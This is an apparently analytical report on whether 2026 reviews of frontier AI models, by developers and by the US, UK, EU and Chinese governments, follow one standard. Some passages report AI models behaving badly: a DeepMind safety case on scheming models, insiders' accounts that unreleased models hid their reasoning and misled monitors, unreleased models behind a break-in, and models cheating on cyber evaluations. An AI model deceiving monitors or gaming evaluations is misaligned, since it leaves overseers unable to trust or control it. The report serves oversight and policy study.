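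But comparing a smaller model with the frontier can hide a change within its own product line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from June, puts its risk from misalignment at "very low" but higher than for previous Sonnet models. A reviewer who compared Sonnet 5 only with a Mythos model would see no advance at the frontier and miss this increase. Reviewers who relied on that comparison could keep missing increases in smaller models' risk until those models matched the riskiest one.

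Opus 5 is a harder case because it performed about as well as its reference model, Mythos 5, on automated tests of chemical and biological ability, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field, and it concluded that Opus 5 was also below the threshold for novel weapons. An error in judging Mythos 5 would therefore weaken the conclusion about Opus 5 as well. The European exception is stricter because it limits benchmark scores.

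Anthropic could tolerate closer results if it gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5. For cybersecurity it nearly did, except that it let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access, to help people who defend software. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that Anthropic achieved this partly by avoiding the relevant training. The relaxed rule is reasonable if finding a flaw is much less dangerous than exploiting it, but attackers could use another model to exploit the flaws Opus 5 finds.

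Anthropic says that Opus 5 has the same ASL-3 biology protections as Opus 4.8, but doesn't mention the extra blocks on Fable 5 in that comparison. If Opus 5 lacks those blocks, Anthropic has made generally available a model that scores similarly to Mythos 5 on automated tests but has weaker biology safeguards than Fable 5. Its justification for doing so would then depend almost entirely on the additional evidence that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than Opus 5.

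### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons has stayed almost the same since Opus 4. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has crossed it. It treats Opus 5 as having crossed the threshold because, as a precaution, it already treated earlier, weaker models that way. It says that once the necessary safeguards are in place, the exact answer matters less and it may discuss the question in less detail.

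That approach is cautious about classification, but the ASL-3 label alone doesn't show whether protections have improved enough between models. Opus 4 and Opus 5 both have ASL-3 protections, although Opus 5 is far more capable and so needs stronger ones to keep the risk constant. Anthropic could have improved its classifiers enough while keeping the label. It describes the remaining risk for Opus 5 as low "but still not negligible".

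Anthropic's threshold for more advanced weapons has changed twice. When Anthropic reviewed Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one definition involved raising a second-tier state weapons programme to first-tier level, according to the blog dave-engineer.pages.dev (2025). The 2026 policy instead referred to helping moderately resourced teams that have expert support. Anthropic changed the wording again in version 3.3, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records, and calls this change a clarification. A model now crosses the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

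In June, weeks after the wording changed, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold. Under the previous wording, significant help to an expert-backed team might have been enough to cross it. This is uncertain because Anthropic may have meant help with known weapons or help with only part of the process. A reviewer who wanted to show that the standard had stayed the same would judge Mythos 5 under both definitions and publish both results.

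Anthropic's threshold for automated research moved further. Until early 2026, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February, Anthropic had trouble showing that Opus 4.6 was below that level. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, describes a test in which Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times faster. The threshold for that task was 100 times, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold improvement with about 40 hours of expert work. The critique argues that Anthropic's conclusion that the model was below the research threshold rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions. Employees' judgments of real work are more informative than a saturated benchmark, but a survey of 16 people with an interest in the result is weak evidence for a major release.

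thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Later that month, Anthropic's new policy replaced the old threshold. By July, a model had to be able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers or cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Opus 5 was "not close" to replacing them, according to Anthropic, and so a question that had been difficult in February had a clear answer in July. The new threshold may describe the danger better, since automating one junior job needn't transform AI research. But it is also much harder to reach, and the change makes the two verdicts poor evidence of a constant standard.

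### An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that was unusually explicit about its reasoning. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough awareness of its own situation. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

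*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an independent assessment by six reviewers, who each worked on it for about one day a week over three months. They compared the safety case with DeepMind's policy and Gemini 2.5's documentation, but couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only exploratory research. If it was only research, its strengths and weaknesses are little evidence of the standard DeepMind applied.

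The reviewers also found gaps that would make it hard to apply the same standard to a later model. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. DeepMind also didn't say whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If it accepted the same argument for two models but gave one to 100 staff and the other to 100,000, it would reach the same conclusion about both, even though the second would have far more opportunities to cause harm.

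The reviewers also doubted the argument itself. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes, without any deception. The reviewers took this as evidence that a model with access to important systems might cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. They also asked for a clear statement of when the safety case would stop being valid, because developers are improving some of the abilities that would undermine it. DeepMind assumes, according to its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that if one model stays below an early-warning level, the models it develops before the next scheduled tests will stay below the threshold. This saves work, but it is safe only if the margin between the warning level and the threshold is large enough for the fastest likely improvement.

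The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. Some of the missing definitions may therefore exist inside the company.

### Models that developers held back in late 2026

According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. Tech Trenches dates the delay from February to June and reports that Amodei thought it had used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months over its rivals. The delay ended with Fable 5, the version with extra blocks.

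Anthropic made a similar decision in November, but reports of it differ. Johnson described a six-week delay to a model's public release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carried a CNN report, described two separate measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Scripps account fits Amodei's words better, since he gave no date for ending the pause on releases. He also said Anthropic had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

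Both the Mythos delay and the November pause suggest that Anthropic makes general release wait for adequate protection against misuse. This practice is stricter than its policy, which no longer promises a pause, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported in February. What counts as adequate is still unknown, and Anthropic hasn't said whether the classifiers it found inadequate in November would have been good enough for Fable 5 in June. If they would have been, Anthropic kept its risk limit and the newer models needed more protection; otherwise, it tightened the limit.

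Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, so outsiders can't confirm that the company moved it. Anthropic had also told prospective investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches acknowledges that a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, and concludes that Anthropic probably did postpone something. METR and the other evaluators inside the company may be able to check more than the public can.

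Some employees doubt that the strongest models can meet any reasonable standard soon. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models as difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some said that models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for their monitors. Others feared that executives would put profit before safety. These are accounts from unnamed insiders, not test results, but with so many sources, it is unlikely that only one or two people hold this view.

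According to Mills, staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. That would reduce misuse by the public, but an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so models kept internal might not get one unless developers or regulators started to require it for internal use.

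## Did the US government's reviews of successive models in 2026 follow one standard?

The US government can test models from competing developers, so unlike any developer, it could hold them all to the same limit. In 2026 it began to restrict models. Its best-documented decisions, all made within a month, concern Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June it limited Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 to approved organisations, but let Fable 5 return to the public without first limiting it in this way. The government never published the risk limit it was trying to enforce, so outsiders can compare its procedures but not how strict they were.

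### Voluntary testing by CAISI

Until June 2026, federal review of frontier models consisted mostly of voluntary testing by a small institute within the Commerce Department, founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and described the change as a shift towards innovation and standards. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

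Under early agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. By mid-2026, CAISI also worked with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). CAISI had no power to restrict a model.

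CAISI published some of its work, including a November 2025 report comparing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. Such reports are useful for judging consistency because one reviewer applies the same tests to several companies' models. They stopped in 2026. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), within days of the June executive order the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments.

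Its leadership changed repeatedly over the same months. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department put Arvind Raman in charge while it sought a permanent successor. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the institute about six months earlier. The institute still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

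Staff changes don't prove that CAISI's judgements changed, but they can make a standard drift at random. A new director can keep to an old standard only if the previous staff wrote down their reasons, and outsiders can't check whether they did.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models.

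A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides by comparing the model with a classified threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. An earlier version of the order reportedly allowed 90 days (TechTarget, 2026).

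The order's 30-day limit covers only the time before partners get the model, though it is often described as a limit on review before release. The order does not limit how long partners may have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government access on 1 September and used the full 30 days, partners would get the model on 1 October. If the government then wanted another 12 days before general release, the public would get it on 13 October, 42 days after the review began, without anyone exceeding the order's limit.

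The order also doesn't specify which test results would make a model too dangerous to release, or what officials should do with such a model. The classified threshold determines only which models the government examines. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's double role in setting the threshold and deciding which models meet it, because nobody outside would catch an error. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks out of 100, and a model solves 52. If the director decided the threshold was too low and raised it to 55, the model would escape designation. Secrecy would prevent outsiders from telling whether the director had corrected a bad test or favoured the developer. A developer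 that felt unfairly treated couldn't sue under the order, because it creates no rights enforceable in court.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials therefore can't use that section as legal authority to require either, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

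### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private firms.

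On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology, and US law counts giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

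The order came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised the problem. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The discussions were private, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

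Anthropic's main defence was about marginal risk. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic added that nearly all new releases would stop if every developer had to recall models over such narrow weaknesses.

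This is strong evidence that the reported weakness gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. It doesn't settle whether the government acted reasonably, because a small weakness may be a warning of a larger one. Suppose there was a 2% chance that someone would soon turn such a weakness into a way around all of a model's safeguards, and that this would cause 1 unit of harm with an ordinary model and 100 units with Fable 5. The expected harm would be 0.02 units for the ordinary model and 2 for Fable 5. Officials could then have restricted only Fable 5 while applying the same standard to every model.

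This argument has some force because Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. But the government has not published such an argument, and Anthropic said no tester had found a way around the safeguards as a whole.

### Partial access, then a full lifting

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations on an approved list, while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. In his letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled technology reaches people who aren't supposed to have it. He reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time".

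A single risk limit could explain why the version with fewer safeguards came back first, because far fewer people would use it. Suppose one user in a million would use an unprotected model for a serious attack. If 100 approved organisations each gave access to 50 people, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.005. Among 100 million members of the public, it would be 100. A limit of 0.01 would therefore allow the restricted release even without safeguards, but would allow the public release only if safeguards stopped at least 99.99% of attackers.

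The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

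Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the behaviour in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after this change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had found insufficient. Without a published assessment, it is unclear whether CAISI was judging overall strength while Commerce was concerned about one weakness, or whether the two disagreed.

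The conditions that Anthropic accepted concern its conduct. None of the three that DW reported sets an acceptable level of risk, such as how often safeguards may fail or how much help an attacker may get. Another developer could learn from them that it should answer officials quickly and share information, but not how safe its model must be.

The letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). However, Mythos 5 was still informally limited to approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners.

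Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any model that "materially" advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards and computing power for testing. The executive order uses a classified threshold, which could stay fixed as models improve, whereas Anthropic's criterion depends on how a new model compares with existing ones. If three companies each reached the same dangerous level a month apart, the order's threshold could cover all three models, but Anthropic's criterion might cover only the first.

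### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it openly as it had planned. OpenAI said the government had asked for a limited preview after being shown the company's plans and the model's capabilities. OpenAI had also told the government who the partners were.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reproduces these statements and reports that the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, 12 days into the preview. According to Axios, OpenAI said before the clearance that government reviews of this kind weren't sustainable. Nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything, but it had good reason to accept the request because its main competitor had just lost access to its own product.

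Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated GPT-5.6 as settling whether the government had singled out Anthropic or was starting a policy for the whole industry, a question open since 12 June. There was reason to suspect it had singled out Anthropic, because in March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for foreign adversaries, and the two were fighting over it in court. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, attributes the export controls to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which doesn't match the account based on Amazon's report.

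The restriction on GPT-5.6 makes it less likely that the government was only targeting Anthropic, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that before the restriction, an observer thought an industry-wide policy and targeting of Anthropic alone were equally likely. Suppose the observer also estimated a 90% chance that the government would restrict OpenAI's next model under an industry-wide policy, and a 20% chance if it was only targeting Anthropic. After the restriction, the observer should put the chance of an industry-wide policy at about 82%. Such a policy could still be stricter with one company than with another.

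### Did similar models get similar treatment?

The table sets out the three models beside the procedure in the executive order, which applies to later models if their developers take part.

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Covered frontier models under the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export controls | Export controls | A government request | A voluntary framework |
| Trigger | The report on Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model | A report of a weakness in the safeguards | OpenAI's briefing on its plans and the model's capabilities | A classified threshold for cyber abilities |
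| Timing | Three days after release to partners | Three days after public release | Before public release | Before release to partners |
| Duration | 14 days without access, then approved organisations only | 18 days of controls | 12 days from limited preview to clearance | Up to 30 days before partners get access; no limit afterwards |
| Conditions | Cooperation, reporting and an approved list of users | Cooperation and reporting; Anthropic also added a new classifier | Access only for partners whose names the government had | The developer and the government choose the partners together |
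| Public reasons | National security, without details on 12 June; later "significant progress" | The same, and later "alignment" with US interests | OpenAI announced the government's request | The order requires no public reasons |

The clearest similarity is between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which both became available to government-approved organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 went straight from suspension to general release. Lutnick's letter, OpenAI's announcement and the executive order all use the term "trusted partners". This is at least some evidence that officials were working towards a common procedure before they had finished the framework.

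The most obvious inconsistency is timing. The government let Anthropic release Fable 5 to the public after weeks of joint testing, then shut it down three days later, but it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 before launch. Officials may have learned from the first case that it is much less disruptive to act before hundreds of millions of people can use a model. If so, the procedure improved, but two companies launching within three weeks of each other still faced different rules.

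The comparison with older models is harder to judge because it depends on why officials acted. If they acted over what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests, they should also have acted against GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says could do the same. If they acted over what it might do with its safeguards removed, the different treatment was justified, because the older models were much less dangerous. The fix raises the same question. If Anthropic had to block behaviour that rivals could leave unblocked, it faced a stricter requirement for that behaviour, but its model was also more dangerous without safeguards.

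Four pieces of information would show whether the reviews followed one standard: each model's score on the same cyber tests without safeguards, its score with them, the number of people who would have access, and the point at which officials refuse. The government could obtain the first three for every developer that cooperates. Models with different scores can still be held to one standard, because a single limit can allow a more capable model to go to fewer people.

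Anthropic identified part of the problem in its own account of the episode. The industry has no agreed way of describing how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is, so governments have no agreed point at which to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft a scale with four criteria:

- how far the weakness takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
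- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could learn about it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria. A government most concerned with how dangerous the model would be without safeguards might score the finding higher or add a fifth criterion. The companies drafting the scale would also have to follow it, which is a reason for caution, but a published scale would at least have shown where Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed.

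### A precedent without reasons

Lutnick mentions no decision about another company's model in the passages that journalists quoted from his letters. The letter of 26 June calls Anthropic's two restricted models the "Covered Models", which is close to the order's term "covered frontier models". But the letter uses the term only to name those two products. It doesn't show that they had met the order's classified threshold, which the agencies had until August to develop.

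The Atlantic Council points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security publicly explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, but negotiated the agreement with Anthropic in private. That left no clear guidance for the next company. A later official could copy the form of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 decisions, with a restriction, an approved list for one model and a set of commitments. But without the reasoning, the official couldn't tell whether a model with a different weakness deserved the same treatment.

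The episode probably influenced developers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic, and it describes the controls as an implicit threat to all future frontier models. It offers no direct evidence about OpenAI's thinking, but the inference is reasonable because OpenAI agreed to the limited preview two weeks after the order against Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion on the day GPT-5.6 appeared, describing the executive order as a de facto system of involuntary approval.

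A precedent of this kind can make developers behave alike without making the reviews consistent. If every company waits for clearance because it fears an export order, officials can still apply a different limit to each. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, also suggests that companies consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Developers might prepare for a repeat of that order, though the next restriction could take a different form.

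### The August framework and later models

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August, and De Mooy wrote on 5 August that the White House intended to keep it secret. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner pointed out that it was unclear who had access to the framework or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Whether the framework can work as a common standard depends partly on who can read it. If only the largest developers know its terms, they can prepare for a review, but a smaller company whose model unexpectedly crosses the threshold can't. Even the largest might struggle to prepare. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent about ten weeks discussing the government's approach with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and national security agencies, and it still called the order of 12 June a misunderstanding.

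OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both came after the framework. Astra is an obvious candidate for designation, because OpenAI rated it "Critical" in cybersecurity and restricted its advanced cyber features. But developers also restrict models under their own policies, so a restriction at release doesn't show that the government asked for one. The public knew about the government's request for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI and Altman announced it. The order doesn't require the NSA to announce which models it has designated, how long it had access to them or what it concluded.

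Testing whether the framework produced a consistent standard would require that information for several models. For example, if the NSA designated Astra but not a rival with similar results on the classified benchmark, that would be evidence of inconsistency. If it designated both but asked only one developer to delay, judging consistency would require knowing why. For now, the public cannot make these comparisons, though officials who know the results could.

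### Why the government might want secrecy and discretion

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen American cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure without slowing innovation. There are good reasons to keep at least the tests classified. If the questions became public, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would stop measuring real ability. Foreign attackers could also learn from the tests which weaknesses in American systems the NSA worries about.

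De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release and keep some technical details secret, but she objects to keeping everything else secret. For decades, export rules have included public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. A company could therefore tell in advance whether its product needed a licence.

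Encryption is easier to regulate in this way because key length is a simple number. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which De Mooy describes as a poor guide to danger. Developers can stay just under the limit, get more ability from the same computation, or improve a model after training with little extra computation. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If a model needed 10^26 operations to become dangerous this year, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 would be just as dangerous in two years, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it. A classified test of hacking ability would probably detect that model. The government can therefore defend its choice of measure, but it could still publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review and the possible outcomes.

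The main argument for discretion is speed. Agencies usually take months to write a formal rule, and the Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, when the framework was still weeks from completion. Because Lutnick could change the approved list at any time, he was able to restore Mythos 5 to defenders quickly, without waiting for a decision about Fable 5. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a clear legal process based on technical facts.

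### The critics' charge

The critics mostly accept the need for some power to restrict models but object to the lack of rules for using it. Four days before the Fable 5 order, Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. De Mooy finds that the practice that followed had no legal basis and rested only on government pressure and companies' reluctance to resist.

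The Center for American Progress worries that a president could favour some companies or parties over others, for example by approving a competitor's model while holding back one from a company he disliked, or by giving one party's national committee early access to the best models and denying it to the other. These cases are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that either has happened. But because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell a fair decision from a corrupt one. The administration was also in litigation with one of the companies whose models it was reviewing.

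The approved lists raise the same problem on a smaller scale. De Mooy reported that about 100 organisations had access in August, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list can use the strongest available model to find flaws in its systems before attackers do, while a similar bank that isn't on the list must wait and can't show that it meets the criteria if it doesn't know them.

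De Mooy also asks what happens when the time for a review runs out and how a developer can challenge a decision. For GPT-5.6, nobody outside the process knew when the review period had started, what would justify an extension or whether OpenAI could release the model if the government missed a deadline. OpenAI could in theory have ignored the request, but the Commerce Department might then have used export controls.

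The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used against them. The Fable 5 case began with a report from researchers at Amazon, which is also one of the companies helping Anthropic draft its scale for judging weaknesses. If such reports lead to shutdowns, the most heavily tested models will be the most likely to face one. Suppose two models have equally weak safeguards, and researchers find problems at the same rate in both. If they spend 1,000 hours on one model and 100 on the other, they will report about ten times as many problems with the first. A government that acts on reports would then restrict the first model and leave the second on the market.

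## Do the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and US states review models alike?

These governments review models very differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own experiments on models from competing companies. The European Commission and the US states mostly examine documents that developers write about themselves, and Chinese officials are mainly concerned with what a chatbot tells the public. Governments are starting to agree on how to run tests and how quickly a company must report an accident, but none of these reviewers seems to have published a limit on how much catastrophic risk a model may pose.

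| Reviewer | What it examines | When | Power | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards, through its own tests | Usually before release | None; developers give access voluntarily | Other models' results on the same tests |
| European Commission | Developers' safety frameworks and reports on each model | Around release, and later if it chooses | It can demand information and access, order recalls and impose fines | Risk tiers that each developer defines |
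| Cyberspace Administration of China | Training data and the answers a public service gives | Before public launch | It can refuse to accept a filing | Numerical pass rates |
| California | Published frameworks, reports on new models, accident reports | At release and after accidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | The developer's own framework |
| New York | Much the same documents | From 1 January 2027 | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | The developer's own framework |

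### Britain's fixed test

AISI can't demand access to a model or block its release. But it runs the same tests on models from several companies, so it can make comparisons that no single developer can.

"The Last Ones", a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates an attack on a company network. A model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished in 3 of 10 attempts,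 and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise ranking. GPT-5.5's three successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The test also does not clearly separate the two versions of Mythos Preview. If they were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would give the newer one six or more about 18% of the time. But the newer version is probably better, because it also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older version never did. Both versions have the same name, so a reviewer who tested only an early one could underestimate the model that the developer released.

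The simulated network is also easier to attack than many real ones, because it has no human defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

To compare models over several years, AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. With it, the results understate what models can do, since performance on the simulated network was still improving at 100 million tokens. Even with the limit, the tasks are becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them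 every time. AISI is now building networks with active defences. It will need to test some older models on them too, or it won't be able to compare models over time, which is also a problem with OpenAI's changing tests.

High scores need checking as well. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 study that found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If one model cheats more than another, the two can get the same score without being equally capable.

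The biggest gap is that AISI publishes no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so each developer still chooses its own limit.

### The Commission's new powers

The European Commission has the legal powers that AISI lacks. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

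The European Commission does not approve models in advance. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must have its safety framework ready at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it. The developer judges the risks against its own tiers, and has less to do if the model closely resembles one that has already passed.

Still, the AI Office may be best placed to notice differences between companies. In its framework, each developer must forecast when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and explain why. If one company expected to reach its next tier in 2028, while a rival with a similar model said it had reached an equivalent tier last spring, the AI Office would see both statements. It could then ask for an explanation, or get access to both models and test them itself. An outsider would probably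 see neither statement, because developers have to publish only summaries, and not always those.

The AI Office could gradually create a common limit by rejecting the most lenient justifications. It did something like this in July 2026, when it discouraged signatories from relaxing their safeguards in response to careless rivals. But other developers would learn from a rejection only if the office published its reasons or changed its general guidance.

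### China's pass marks

China's review uses the most exact numbers but addresses a different problem. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. Because companies can't lawfully launch such a service without filing, the requirement works much like a licence in practice. The rules exempt research and internal use.

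The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, describes what the assessment should contain. The letter "T" marks it as a recommended standard, not a compulsory one, but companies have a strong reason to follow it if officials judge filings by it. The main numbers are:

- at least 90% of answers must be acceptable in a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions;
- the model must refuse at least 95% of questions that it ought to refuse;
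- it must refuse no more than 5% of questions that it ought to answer.

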